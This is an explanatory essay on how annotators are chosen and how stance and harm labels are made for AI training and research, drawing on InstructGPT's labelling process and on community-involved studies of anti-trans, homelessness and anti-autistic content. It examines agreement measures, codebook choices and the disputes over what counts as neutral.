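# Recruiting members of affected communities to label harm in AI training data: lessons from stance research

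## What are stance labels and safety labels, and who usually supplies them?

Annotation means labeling texts, images or the outputs of an AI model so that people can count them or use them to train and test a model. Researchers studying online opinion mostly want to know what position a post takes. Companies that build AI models want to know, among other things, whether a text is harmful. In both fields, the annotators are usually hired workers, students or researchers with no particular tie to the people a text is about. Some opinion researchers instead recruit from the affected community, meaning the people whom a kind of content is about or aimed at and who are harmed when someone misjudges it. Whether AI developers would get better labels by doing the same depends first on what the two kinds of label record.

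An invented post about refugees reads, "Let them all in. Somebody has to clean our toilets." The writer probably favours admitting refugees, but many readers would say the post demeans them. The writer of a second invented post, "No more refugees until the school has places for the children already here", opposes admission without insulting anyone. Both judgements about the first post may change if its writer is a refugee mocking the way other people talk.

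A stance label records whether a text shows its author to be in favour of, against or neutral towards a target. Mohammad, Sobhani and Kiritchenko (2016) defined the task this way in *Stance and Sentiment in Tweets*, where the target can be a person, a policy, a movement or anything else the researcher picks in advance. One of their examples is a tweet insisting that pregnant women are more than "walking incubators", which is labelled "favour" if the target is "legalization of abortion" but "against" if the target is "pro-life movement". Bhattacharya, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing user stance detection on social media using language models*, distinguish stance, which is public, from attitude, an evaluation that a person holds privately and may never post.

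A 2016 competition, SemEval-2016 Task 6, used Mohammad and colleagues' tweet dataset, and the dataset's three labels (favour, against and neither) became the usual scheme. The annotators originally had a fourth option for tweets that were truly neutral, but they chose it for fewer than 1% of items, so the researchers merged it with "no clue". "Neither" therefore mostly means that the reader could not tell. Most of the target-specific datasets listed in *A Survey of Stance Detection on Social Media* (Zhang, Dai and colleagues, 2024) use this scheme or a close variant.

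A safety label is a judgement that a text or model output is harmful or acceptable, which developers use to train or test an AI system. It has no standard scale. Unlike a stance label, it requires a decision about how much apparent harm makes a text unacceptable. An annotator can be certain what a writer thinks of refugees and still be unsure whether to label the post harmful.

When researchers give the same items both stance and safety labels, the two overlap only in part. Grimminger and Klinger (2021), in *Hate Towards the Political Opponent*, labelled 3,000 tweets from the 2020 US election campaign. They marked 18.5% of the tweets against Trump and 26.7% of those against Biden as hateful or offensive, along with 12.9% of the tweets in favour of Trump and 11.4% of those in favour of Biden. Shah, Shiwakoti and colleagues (2024), in *MemeCLIP*, collected 5,063 images about the LGBTQ+ movement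 and told annotators to distinguish strong disagreement from hate. The annotators found 2,482 hateful images but only 1,696 that opposed the movement, so at least 786 hateful images were supportive or neutral. Some of that hate was presumably aimed at the movement's opponents, since the guidelines list J.K. Rowling and the restaurant chain Chick-fil-A as possible targets.

Other researchers merge the two questions. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of German TikTok comments, uses the label "anti-immigrant" for both hostility towards immigrants and opposition to immigration policies, including calls for stricter borders. Both invented posts could get that label, the second only because of its politics. A classifier trained on such labels would treat a policy opinion and a slur alike. Choosing different annotators would not fully fix this, because the problem would be in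 the codebook, the written definitions and rules that annotators follow.

### Where safety labels enter an AI system

The best-documented case, though old for this field, is InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used human judgement at several points in making it.

Labellers first wrote example answers to users' requests, and the researchers trained the model to imitate them. Next, labellers ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to the same request. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs, each with a winner and a loser. From these pairs the researchers trained a reward model, a second model that gives every answer a score *r*. It learns scores such that the probability of a labeller preferring answer A to answer B is

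1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

If A scores one point higher than B, the predicted chance that a labeller prefers A is about 73%. The researchers then trained the main model to produce answers with high scores. The model therefore learns about a labeller's sense of harm only as part of an overall preference, which also reflects helpfulness, accuracy and style. How much harm counts in that preference depends on the instructions. Ouyang and colleagues told labellers to put helpfulness first when they ranked answers for training, and truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation.

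Labellers also ticked boxes to record whether each answer contained violent content, denigrated a protected class, gave harmful advice and so on. An earlier version had a single box for "potentially harmful", which the researchers dropped because it required too much speculation about how people would use the text.

Developers also use labels to train safety classifiers, which are separate models that sort text into harmful and acceptable. They can run these classifiers over training data, users' requests or a model's answers. Ouyang and colleagues used an existing classifier, the Perspective API, to score their models' outputs for toxicity. Finally, people or classifiers grade finished models on test sets. In one such test, labellers rated outputs from 0 to 2. The middle grade included text that "could be considered toxic by some people", which requires labellers to guess how other people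 would react.

The same team of contractors produced InstructGPT's training data and carried out its main evaluations. This is convenient, but a harm the team fails to recognise can then be missed in both training and evaluation.

### Applying a rule or reporting a reading

"Is this post hateful?" can be a request for an annotator's own opinion or an instruction to apply somebody else's definition. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, call the first approach descriptive and the second prescriptive. Like a survey, descriptive annotation records what different people believe, including where they disagree. Prescriptive annotation aims for data that reflects one belief, the one written in the codebook. A social media company that wants a classifier to enforce its content policy needs prescriptive labels.

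To show the difference, Röttger and colleagues gave the same 200 tweets to three groups of 20 crowd workers in the UK. The first group answered whether they personally felt that each post was hateful. The second judged whether each post met the criteria for hate speech, using detailed guidelines. The third answered the same question as the second, but with only a short definition. Pairs of annotators agreed on 93.7% of judgements in the group with full guidelines, 73.9% in the personal-opinion group and 72.5% in the short-definition group. The researchers had deliberately picked tweets on which earlier annotators had split, so the gap is probably wider than on ordinary posts. People given only a brief definition seem to have fallen back on their own views, which means that a dataset can appear prescriptive but record annotators' personal opinions without anyone intending it.

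Much safety labelling may be of that in-between sort. In *Decoding Alignment*, a survey of what AI developers have published about this work, Chalkidis (2025) notes that Anthropic's researchers in 2022 largely left their crowd workers to interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves.

The distinction bears directly on what recruiting from an affected community could achieve. In a descriptive project, recruits change whose opinions the data contain. In a prescriptive one, they are supposed to set their own opinions aside, so their knowledge can help them see what a post means but is not meant to move the line. To move the line they would have to help write the codebook. Röttger and colleagues make a related point when they warn that choosing the one belief to encode can shut out minority views if marginalised people take no part in the choice. (In some stance studies community members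 also choose the search terms for collecting posts, which affects the data before anyone labels anything.)

### Who does the labelling

Stance researchers have chosen labellers with varied backgrounds. Mohammad and colleagues used crowd workers living in the United States, at least eight per tweet. Grimminger and Klinger used three students of computational linguistics, one of whom labelled the final corpus alone. Shah and colleagues used five people with experience in language technology and some prior understanding of the LGBTQ+ movement. For the tweets about the MeToo movement in *#MeTooMA*, Gautam, Mathur and colleagues (2019) avoided crowd workers because the material was sensitive, and employed three specialists with advanced degrees in clinical psychology and gender studies. Such subject knowledge is a different qualification from first-hand experience, though the two may overlap.

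For InstructGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelancing site Upwork and the data company Scale AI. The researchers wanted people who were good at spotting harmful outputs and sensitive to the preferences of different groups. They measured how often each candidate agreed with the researchers' labels for sensitive content and rankings of answers, and they graded the candidates' own answers to delicate requests on a scale of 1 to 7. Because the company could not legally hire on demographic criteria, they instead asked candidates to name the topics or cultural groups for which they felt able to identify sensitive speech. The researchers made the final choice subjectively, with soft cut-offs at 75% agreement on both agreement tests and 6 out of 7 for the written answers.

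Agreement with the researchers is a reasonable check on care and comprehension, but it also favours people who see harm where the researchers do. A candidate who flagged things the researchers had missed would have lost marks, and the researchers could not have told that candidate from a careless one by the score alone. Mohammad and colleagues used a milder version of this filter. They hid questions they had already answered themselves among the rest, and barred any worker who got more than 30% of these wrong.

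It is hard to tell how much the screening mattered. Ouyang and colleagues hired a second set of labellers without any screening, and they preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of the older GPT-3 at about the same rate as the screened team did. This is some reassurance about ordinary requests but weak evidence about harm, because labellers ticked most of the harm boxes too rarely for the researchers to find significant differences between models. Only 19 labellers answered a survey about their backgrounds. Of these, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American, and about three quarters were under 35. The researchers acknowledged that the model reflected the labellers' preferences and their own, and did not claim that it represented human values in general.

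Developers have since published much less. Chalkidis reviewed documents up to September 2025 for six model families from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Alibaba. Early papers on GPT, Claude and Llama describe hiring or screening in some detail. He found nothing further on how OpenAI chose its labellers for GPT-4 and its successors, and nothing at all for Google's Gemma or Alibaba's Qwen. Anthropic's documents for Claude 3 and 4 mention outside platforms that manage its data workers but don't describe who the workers are.

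Part of the reason may be that models now do much of the work. Meta reported that most of the data for the later training stages of Llama 3 came from models. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, GPT-5.2 was the annotator given the "anti-immigrant" definition. When a model does the labelling, people still influence the result through the definition in the prompt and whatever earlier human judgements shaped the model, so whose sense of harm counts depends on who wrote that definition and who made those judgements.

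### What agreement measures

Researchers usually vouch for their labels by reporting how often annotators agree. Raw percentages can mislead, because two people who label at random will also agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

A value of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance, and a negative value means less than chance. Suppose two annotators read the same 100 posts and agree on 80 of them.

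| | Both flag | Only one flags | Neither flags | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each flags 50 posts | 40 | 20 | 40 | 50% | 0.6 |
| Each flags 10 posts, never the same ones | 0 | 20 | 80 | 82% | −0.11 |

In the first case, both annotators would flag a quarter of the posts by chance and both would pass another quarter, so their 80% agreement is well above the expected 50%. In the second, each annotator passes 90% of the posts, so they would agree on 82% by chance (0.9 × 0.9 plus 0.1 × 0.1). Their raw agreement is also 80%, slightly below that level, and they never agreed that a post was harmful. The second case is more realistic for safety work, where harmful items are often rare.

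Fleiss' kappa applies the same idea to larger groups of annotators, and Krippendorff's alpha is a more general measure that also handles missing labels. In Röttger and colleagues' experiment, Fleiss' kappa was 0.78 for the group given full guidelines, 0.20 for the group asked for personal opinions and 0.15 for the group given the short definition. InstructGPT's labellers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, before correcting for chance. Chance agreement on a choice between two answers would be about 50%, so this corresponds to a kappa of roughly 0.45, ignoring ties.

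Annotators tend to agree less on harm than on stance, though the gap varies. Gautam and colleagues' specialists reached an alpha of 0.90 for stance and 0.78 for hate speech. Grimminger and Klinger's first two annotators began with kappas above 0.8 for stance towards Trump and Biden, but −0.02 for hate, which rose to 0.73 after two rounds of discussion. Much of that gain came from settling conventions, such as counting political name-calling ("Dementia Joe") as hateful, and another team could have agreed just as well on the opposite convention.

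Low agreement between annotators means different things in different kinds of project. Under a prescriptive codebook it is a fault to trace, since either the annotators misapplied the rules or the rules were inadequate. In a descriptive project it may reflect sincere differences of opinion or carelessness, and the agreement coefficient does not distinguish between them. The coefficient also does not show who is right. If two annotators out of ten label a comment harmful and the other eight label it harmless, agreement drops by the same amount whether the two have recognised a coded insult, are oversensitive, or are pressing a political case. Separate evidence is needed to establish whether members of a targeted group label harm differently.

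Common data-cleaning methods tend to remove such cases before anyone examines them. Mohammad and colleagues kept only the tweets on which at least 60% of annotators chose the same stance and discarded the other 28%. Their measure of agreement, the average share of annotators who chose the most popular label, rose from 73.1% to 81.85%. Some of the discarded tweets were garbled or vague, but others may have been clear to the few annotators who knew the background.

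## What do community members supply to a stance study besides labels?

Before labeling begins, members of the affected community can help decide which posts to collect and what the labels will mean. The posts they label can later serve as examples for a language model. Leitner, Dorn and colleagues (2025) drew on community knowledge in all three ways in *Characterizing Network Structure of Anti-Trans Actors on TikTok*. They wanted to know how people who post for and against trans people interact on TikTok, so they had to find both kinds of video and tell them apart.

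### Search terms

The researchers searched by hashtag. They chose their seed keywords, the first search terms in a data collection, by looking through the Twitter accounts of prominent trans users and prominent anti-trans figures. They also relied on one author's knowledge as a trans person who follows these debates online.

They then extended the list by snowball sampling. In its original form, this means asking the first people in a study to recommend others, who recommend others in turn. Leitner and colleagues did it with hashtags. They downloaded videos that carried the seed hashtags, looked at which other hashtags appeared on them, kept the ones relevant to trans or nonbinary identity and searched again. They ended up with 41 anti-trans hashtags, 26 pro-trans ones and 59,860 videos. (For a dataset of transphobic posts, Lameiro, Dunagan and colleagues (2025), in *TIDEs*, worked outwards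 from a single Tumblr tag in much the same way, and found some of their Reddit forums through lists that users had compiled.)

TikTok often returns no results for explicit anti-trans slurs, so a list of slurs would have been a poor substitute for community members' knowledge. People who want to express the same hostility there use euphemisms and coded phrases, such as the hashtag "#ywnbaw", which stands for "you will never be a woman". The hashtag "#ywnbam", which an outsider might guess by analogy, turned up few videos. People attacking trans men were much more likely to use "#savethetomboys" or "#genderconfusion".

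Channon and Mathieson (2025), in *Automated Detection of Mainstreamed Transphobic Content on YouTube*, found a similar pattern in about 49,000 comments, most of them from the channels of five right-wing commentators. Their classifier flagged 7,965 comments as transphobic, few of which contained slurs or open hatred. More than a third were about children, often in the voice of a worried parent, and another third were about the definition of "woman". Channon and Mathieson defined transphobia broadly, as any negative attitude towards trans people because they are trans, and they acknowledge that the classifier missed some transphobic comments and wrongly flagged others. Even so, a filter for slurs would have missed most of the flagged comments. They developed their labels from YouTube's rules, earlier research and advice from scholars of extremism, so affected people are not the only possible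 source of this kind of knowledge.

Search terms suggested by community members can add many hostile posts to a collection and still miss others. In an invented example, users have written 1,000 hostile posts about a group. A search for slurs finds 300, and phrases suggested by members of the group find another 400. This more than doubles the collection, and a classifier trained on it will have seen the coded phrases. But 300 hostile posts are still missing, and a test set drawn from the other 700 can't measure how well the classifier detects them. If the classifier catches 90% of the 700, the researchers may report that it catches 90% of hostile posts. The true figure could be anywhere from 63%, if it misses all the uncollected posts, to 93%, if it catches them all.

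The posts that the search misses probably differ from those it finds. Snowball sampling finds only hashtags that appear alongside ones already on the list, so it can miss a set of users with their own vocabulary, or people who don't use hashtags at all. Researchers can check for this by labelling a random sample of all posts, but when hostile posts are rare, they have to label many posts to find a few hostile ones. If the 1,000 hostile posts were scattered among 100,000 posts, a random sample of 1,000 would contain about ten of them, and the search would have missed about three of those ten. Leitner and colleagues do not report such a check.

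Coded phrases also bring in a lot of irrelevant material. "#groomer" can be an accusation that trans people prey on children, or it can be attached to a video about dog grooming. The researchers tried to filter out videos whose other hashtags pointed to a different subject, but this only partly worked. Of the 300 videos they later labelled by hand, 200 carried at least one anti-trans hashtag, yet the annotators judged only 52 of the 300 to be anti-trans. Inferring stance from the hashtags alone would therefore have mislabelled at least 148 of those 200 videos. Some of these were presumably rebuttals that used the other side's hashtags to reach its audience.

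### Categories and labels

The taxonomy has three main labels: pro-trans, anti-trans and neutral. The anti-trans sublabels record whom a video targets (trans women, trans men, or nonbinary and intersex people) and where the hostility comes from (the political right, feminists who exclude trans women, or other trans people). The pro-trans sublabels cover celebrating trans lives, refuting anti-trans claims and connecting trans rights to other causes.

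Leitner and colleagues took most of the anti-trans categories from gender studies, though some of the vocabulary came from the community. A Tumblr user coined "exorsexism" in 2016 for the belief that everyone is exclusively male or exclusively female. The pro-trans categories came largely from patterns the researchers noticed in the videos. Distinctions like these can help annotators notice things that are easy to overlook. The researchers point out, for example, that "protect women" sounds harmless but can imply that trans women are not women and that other women need protection from them. Someone campaigning against domestic violence might use the same phrase without implying either.

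The paper's abstract describes the annotators as hired experts from the trans and nonbinary community. According to its methods section, they were two researchers already on the project who had experience of trans activism. Two of the paper's four authors are nonbinary, so the annotators may well have been authors. One annotator labelled all 300 videos, and the other labelled 50 of them as a check. Their kappa was 0.64, which is fairly good for judgements of this kind, but only one person labelled the other 250 videos.

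The same small team chose the hashtags, wrote the definitions and supplied the labels, so an oversight at one stage could easily have gone unnoticed at the next, as with InstructGPT's contractors. The authors plan to hire more annotators, particularly trans people of colour, and expect this to expose biases in the current labels.

### Labelled examples for a language model

Two people could not label 59,860 videos, so the researchers used Meta's model Llama 3 to label them. They gave it a transcript of each video's soundtrack and the creator's written description. For the 31.7% of videos that the researchers could not download, it had only the description.

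The researchers tested three versions of the classifier by comparing their answers with the annotators' labels. In the simplest, the model worked from instructions alone. In the second, software searched a store of labelled examples for up to three that were most similar to each video's text, then added them to the instructions. This technique is called retrieval-augmented generation. The stored items are seed examples, the first labelled items that guide annotators or a model. In the third version, the software could also retrieve definitions from the codebook.

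| What the model received | Overall accuracy | Pro-trans videos found | Anti-trans videos found | "Anti-trans" answers that were correct | Neutral videos found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions only | 47% | 28% | 62% | 43% | 74% |
| Instructions and examples | 61% | 58% | 58% | 39% | 68% |
| Instructions, examples and definitions | 67% | 76% | 67% | 37% | 51% |

The improvement of 20 percentage points began from a very low starting point. The annotators had labelled 160 of the 300 videos pro-trans, so a program that gave this answer every time would have scored 53%. Most of the improvement was also in recognising pro-trans videos. Working back from the percentages, the full system correctly labelled about 77 more of these than the model with instructions only, but just three more anti-trans ones, and it wrongly labelled about 17 more videos anti-trans. If the aim were to find hostile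 content, the three extra correct labels would not justify the additional errors.

The share of "celebration of trans existence" videos that the model found rose from 38% to 80%. This category includes videos in which trans people mention that they are trans while talking about a hobby or a favourite band. Leitner and colleagues see the original low score as a sign that the model lacked the community's perspective, in which living openly is itself a form of resistance. They may be right, but a reader without the codebook, trans or not, might reasonably call such a video about knitting neutral. Some of the rise therefore reflects the model learning the team's convention rather than understanding the videos better.

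The researchers tested the classifier on all 300 labelled videos, and the paper does not mention a separate set for the examples. If the software could retrieve the video that the model was classifying, along with its label, some of the improvement came from looking up the answer. The store of examples also had pro-trans and anti-trans sections but no neutral one, which may help explain why the model became worse at recognising neutral videos.

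These errors probably made the study's ratios of anti-trans to pro-trans users on TikTok too high. The researchers ran the full system on the videos in their network and found about five anti-trans users for every pro-trans user among those who tagged or replied to one another. Among users who made videos incorporating someone else's, the ratio was 2.5 to 1. In the hand-labelled sample, the same system had labelled about 94 videos anti-trans when only 52 were, and about 134 pro-trans when 160 were. Anti-trans users may still have been in the majority in these networks.

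### The dispute over "neutral"

The study's most contentious choice is to define a video as "neutral" only if it has nothing to do with trans people. Every video about them must therefore be labeled pro-trans or anti-trans.

Leitner and colleagues give three reasons. Society treats being cisgender (not trans) as normal and tends to overlook trans people, so a view that seems neutral may already be slanted against them. Earlier researchers had trouble finding neutral coverage of trans issues because opinion is so polarised. Leitner and colleagues also argue that treating both sides equally implies that they are morally equivalent, even when one does much more harm.

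Other studies support part of this argument. According to *A Social Media Analysis of Discourse on the Israel–Palestine Conflict on Telegram* (2026), messages from politically committed channels often look neutral but take a side through their choice of words, and annotators label them inconsistently. On less bitter subjects, too, annotators disagree most often about whether a text is neutral. For *Mawqif-XT* (2026), Albalawi, Albadi and colleagues had three people label each of 996 Arabic tweets about women driving, electric cars and a three-term school year. Of the disagreements, 66% were between "none" and one of the two sides.

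Without a neutral label, an annotator who can't tell whether a post takes a side has to choose one for it. Some posts about trans people don't take a side, such as a brief report of a court ruling, a sincere question about hormones or a fair summary of two opposing arguments. Most researchers would call these neutral. *Can Decision Models Understand Stance?* (2026) counts texts as neutral if they only report information or are too ambiguous to classify, and *Journalism-Guided Agentic In-Context Learning for News Stance Detection* (2025) uses the label for articles with an objective tone and balanced quotations.

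Whether annotators can label a video as neither supportive nor hostile can change a study's results a great deal. Imagine 100 videos about trans people, of which 40 are supportive, 20 are hostile and 40 are neither. Under the usual scheme, 20% are hostile. Under the rule that Leitner and colleagues adopted, annotators must divide the last 40 between the two sides, so the hostile share could be anywhere from 20% to 60%. The results will also show every video taking a side, because the codebook allows no other label. In the actual sample, the annotators judged 212 of the 300 videos to be about trans people, but the labels do not record how many of those were reports, questions or balanced discussions, so it is impossible to tell how much the rule mattered.

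One alternative is to have separate labels for "neutral" and "irrelevant". *Zero-shot Tweet-Level Stance Detection Enhanced by External Knowledge and Reflective Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) describes a dataset that does this and counts a post that criticises or endorses both sides as neutral. Its very high agreement, with a required kappa of at least 0.9, is weak evidence that annotators can tell the two apart in hard cases, because the researchers discarded texts that were too simple to judge and created the irrelevant items artificially, by pairing texts with unrelated targets. Datasets concerned only with harm can avoid making this distinction. For example, the "not transphobic" label that Lameiro and colleagues used covers posts about trans people as well as posts about other things.

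The four-label scheme seems better for measuring stance. Neutral wording can conceal hostility, which is a reason to teach annotators to spot it, as much of the taxonomy does, and to have them label those posts anti-trans. But it doesn't follow that nobody can report a court ruling neutrally. Separate labels also let a researcher who rejects the idea of neutrality reassign the neutral posts later, whereas recovering those posts from three-label data would mean labelling everything again. The distinction would matter even more if a developer reused the data to train a safety classifier, because without a neutral label the classifier might learn to treat an ordinary news report as an attack on trans people.

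### Affected people and the organisations that serve them

Karr, Herbst and colleagues (2025) studied attitudes to homelessness in *Not in My Backyard*, using 50,087 texts from Reddit, X, news articles and council meetings in ten US cities. They worked with two non-profits in South Bend, Indiana: Motels4Now, which provides housing for homeless people, and Broadway Christian Parish. The partners wanted to monitor the kind of public backlash that makes it hard to open a shelter.

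A scale running from "pro" to "anti" was not much use to the partners. They wanted to distinguish towns where people object to a particular site from towns where people think the homeless deserve their fate, because the two need different responses. The researchers therefore expanded an existing set of nine categories to 16, any number of which can apply to the same text. Experts from the non-profits chose five of them to represent negative bias: opposition to having services nearby, harmful generalisations, judgements about who deserves help, racism and rhetorical questions. They left out criticism of government or society because it often appears in neutral reporting and constructive advocacy, so including it would have inflated the measured rate of bias.

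The codebook includes rhetorical questions as a bias category because the partners had noticed that people often use sarcastic questions to belittle homeless people without using slurs. A researcher might well have missed this. But the codebook defines the category simply as a question that doesn't call for an answer and is often meant to make a point, which also covers questions in support of homeless people, such as "How many more people have to freeze before we open a shelter?" Rhetorical questions were the most common of the five bias categories in the hand-labelled data, with 148 texts, against 118 for harmful generalisations and 42 for opposition to nearby services. A count of all five categories could therefore include a good deal of advocacy for homeless people.

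Three annotators, drawn from graduate researchers and the partners' staff, labelled 1,698 texts. The partners trained them with a written guide, practice texts and discussions with experts. A category applied to a text if at least two annotators chose it. After the training, they still often disagreed about what counted as opposition to nearby services. At least one annotator marked it in 177 texts, but all three marked it in only four.

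Karr and colleagues used these labels to check six language models, all of which overestimated local opposition. A majority of annotators applied the label to 2.5% of texts, and the models, on average, applied it to an extra 11.5%. The models seem to have treated any mention of housing as a sign of opposition to it. Without human labels, the researchers would not have discovered this, and a city using the models could have concluded that its residents were far more hostile to shelters than they were. However, the size of the error depends on the majority rule. GPT-4.1 applied the label to about 6.5% of texts, which is too many by that rule but fewer than the 10.4% in which at least one annotator saw opposition.

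Seed examples made less difference here than in the TikTok study, though the comparison is loose because the two studies used different models and measures. Adding five labelled texts to the instructions raised GPT-4.1's average score from 41.6 to 43.5 out of 100, on a measure that penalises both missed items and false alarms. Five fixed examples can't illustrate 16 categories very well, and software that picks similar examples for each new text may do better.

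The two studies also differed in who gave advice. The TikTok researchers drew on trans and nonbinary people's knowledge of content about people like themselves. The homelessness study took advice from people who provide services or work on policy. Marshall Smith, who helped design the categories in monthly meetings, works for both the parish and the City of South Bend. Some of the partners' staff may have been homeless at some point, but the paper does not describe their expertise in those terms.

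Cooper, Horne and colleagues (2022), in *A Systematic Review and Thematic Analysis of Community-Collaborative Approaches to Computing Research*, reviewed 47 papers about projects with communities. They note that participatory design, an older tradition of involving users in the design of technology, often meant working with individuals inside formal organisations. They favour treating community members as fellow researchers, starting with the choice of problem. But they don't regard participation as always good. Requiring every project to have a visible community member could force people to reveal a stigmatised identity, which working through an organisation can avoid.

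Organisations also know things that the people they serve may not. Someone who has attended planning meetings for years will recognise the objections that tend to stop a shelter from opening, while a person who has slept in a shelter knows what it is like inside and which polite phrases people use when they want you to leave. Either might have improved the study's search terms. The researchers reused 11 general expressions from their earlier work, such as "unhoused" and "soup kitchen", and acknowledge that the list may miss local vocabulary.

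The two kinds of adviser could also disagree about labels. Suppose someone comments, "I spent a month in that shelter and got robbed twice. Please don't open another one here." The comment opposes a local service, so it fits the study's definition of "not in my backyard" and would count as bias against homeless people. A shelter provider might accept that label, while other former residents might read the comment as a complaint about how the provider runs its shelters.

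## How do annotators who know a harm at first hand agree on what counts?

Two people can share an experience and still disagree about which words are harmful. Rizvi, Rizvi and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Fragility and Persona Bias in LLM-Generated Autistic Communication*, asked two autistic adults to label 100 Reddit sentences as anti-autistic or not. The two disagreed about 52 of them, about as many as if they had labelled at random by coin toss. They later agreed on labels for the most disputed sentences by discussing them. Another pair might have agreed more often or settled on different labels, but the result is a reason not to treat one autistic annotator's view as the view of autistic people.

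### Six rounds of labelling

Rizvi, Morales-Flores and colleagues (2025), in *From Granular Grief to Binary Belief*, had already studied where such disagreements come from. An autistic researcher led the project, and four of the six annotators were neurodivergent. That term covers ADHD and dyslexia as well as autism, so some of the four may not have been autistic. Five were graduate students and the sixth was an expert on detecting hate speech. All six had some training on autism before they began.

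The annotators labelled sentences from Twitter and Reddit that contained "autism", "autistic" or a slur for people with intellectual disabilities. After each round, they discussed the sentences they disagreed on most, and the researchers revised the labels in response. Every round used new sentences.

| Round | What annotators chose between | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Explicitly ableist, implicitly ableist, not ableist | −0.3 |
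| 2 | The same, plus "unrelated" | 0.2 |
| 3 | Explicitly or implicitly ableist, explicitly or implicitly anti-autistic, not ableist, unrelated | Little better than round 2 |
| 4 | Anti-autistic, not anti-autistic, unrelated | Highest overall |
| 5 | Answers to fixed questions, which a hidden formula turned into a score from −1 to 3 | Lower than round 4 |
| 6 | Which of two sentences is more ableist | Lowest of the methods in rounds 4 to 6 |

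Agreement was worse than chance in round 1. Rizvi and colleagues give figures in their text only for the first two rounds, but they call the agreement the group eventually reached "moderate", conventionally a kappa of about 0.4 to 0.6.

At first the annotators wanted more categories because they expected narrow ones to be easier to apply. In a final co-design session over Zoom, they relabelled sentences alone and in pairs, then devised their own scheme. It had a single question, whether a sentence was anti-autistic, and they agreed to answer "no" whenever they needed more context.

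### Did discussion or simpler labels raise agreement?

Using fewer categories can raise agreement scores even if no annotator changes their mind. Two people who disagree about whether a sentence is implicitly or explicitly ableist will agree once those labels are merged. Rizvi and colleagues guarded against this by converting every round's labels to "anti-autistic" or "not anti-autistic" before they compared scores. Disagreements over implicit and explicit therefore didn't count in any round, so dropping that distinction can't by itself have raised the score.

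Dropping the separate "ableist" category could have raised agreement. Suppose a sentence contains the slur but doesn't mention autism. In round 3, one annotator might have labeled it explicitly ableist and another explicitly anti-autistic, and these labels would presumably have been converted to a "no" and a "yes". The annotators did argue about which category the slur belonged in. In round 4, without the "ableist" category, both might have chosen "anti-autistic".

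But by then the annotators had also held three discussions and received new definitions and a glossary. No comparison group had only the discussions or only the new labels. The form of the question seems to have mattered, because in later rounds, after at least as much discussion, the annotators agreed less when they had to compare pairs of sentences.

There is also some evidence that simple labels are not enough. *AUTALIC* (Rizvi, Strickland and colleagues, 2024) used a similar scheme for 2,400 Reddit sentences, each labeled by three annotators. The nine annotators were undergraduate volunteers, at least three of them neurodivergent. They had an orientation session and a glossary and could discuss the work as needed, but did not go through repeated rounds of discussion and revision. Their average Fleiss' kappa was 0.25, which is low partly because ableist sentences were rare. The annotators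 chose that label 14% of the time, and at that rate a kappa of 0.25 means that pairs of annotators agreed on about 82% of sentences. Even so, the earlier group's discussions probably contributed to its agreement.

Some of the inconsistency came from annotators disagreeing with themselves. In preliminary studies for AUTALIC, their average self-agreement score was −0.06, no better than chance. For AUTALIC itself, it was 0.21. People who can't reproduce their own labels are unlikely to match anyone else's, though some of them may have changed their minds because they had learned something. Annotators in the six-round study asked to be able to change old labels for that reason.

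Discussion pushed labels toward "ableist" more than away from it. In round 3, half of the annotators had individually marked certain sentences as ableist but not anti-autistic, but as a group they labelled all of those sentences explicitly anti-autistic. They also felt less confident about calling a sentence "not ableist" in front of the others, and tended to choose "unrelated" instead. The stricter annotators may have had better arguments, but a group could also reach agreement only because it is awkward to tell colleagues, some of whom may be autistic, that a sentence about autistic people is fine.

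Agreement within a team may not extend to a new member. In *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (2026), three experienced annotators scored 0.62 on Gwet's AC1, a chance-corrected measure of agreement that works better than kappa when one label is much more common than the other. In the next round, a psychology PhD student replaced one of them, a psychology professor, and the score fell to 0.22. The newcomer found stigma in 66.7% of items, while the two returning annotators found it in 30.0% and 24.7%. Even if the newcomer had flagged everything the other two did, she or he would have disagreed with each of them on more than a third of the items. Much of the drop therefore came from a difference in threshold, meaning how much apparent harm an annotator requires before calling an item harmful.

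### Is it anti-autistic to call autism a disease?

Discussion could not have settled everything in the autism study, because one of its rules reflects one side of a wider dispute. Under Rizvi and colleagues' guidelines, a sentence is implicitly anti-autistic if it describes autism as an illness, disease or disorder, focuses on diagnosing or curing it, or calls non-autistic people "typically developing". The guidelines exempt autistic people asking for help or discussing their own lives.

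The rule follows from the idea of neurodiversity, which treats autism as one valid way for a brain to work, not a defect. On this view, calling autism a disease, however politely, implies that autistic people need fixing. Many autistic people find the word demeaning, and an annotator who knows this will notice a slight that others would miss.

But the rule covers much of ordinary speech. Taken literally, it would make "My son was diagnosed with autism spectrum disorder in March" (an invented example) implicitly anti-autistic, although "autism spectrum disorder" is the official diagnosis and appears in the study's own glossary. Most clinicians would presumably reject the rule for that reason, as would many parents of children who can't speak or who need constant care, and autistic people who regard their autism as a disorder and want treatment for parts of it.

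The AUTALIC annotators often disagreed about sentences containing medical terminology or stereotypes, despite having learned about neurodiversity in their orientation. Rizvi and colleagues examined 100 of the sentences with the most disagreement and found such language in 48 of them. One sentence said that ABA "can be very beneficial to low-functioning autists who can't speak". ABA, or applied behaviour analysis, is a therapy that many autistic activists oppose because they believe it trains people to hide autistic traits. A parent whose child learned to speak during ABA might read the sentence as a statement of fact, while an autistic adult who went through ABA might read it as an endorsement of abuse.

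Another disputed sentence came from someone who had come to accept autism as part of themselves and then felt "like an idiot and immensely confused". In their notes, an annotator objected to the insult, the negativity about autistic identity and the medical language. The writer appears to be autistic, so a strict reading of the rules could lead a filter to remove an autistic person's account of their own life.

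Rizvi and colleagues acknowledge that even autistic people differ significantly over what is anti-autistic. They cite a survey in which 87% of autistic American adults preferred "autistic person" to "person with autism". About one in eight did not share that preference, even though the question is much simpler than whether autism is a disorder.

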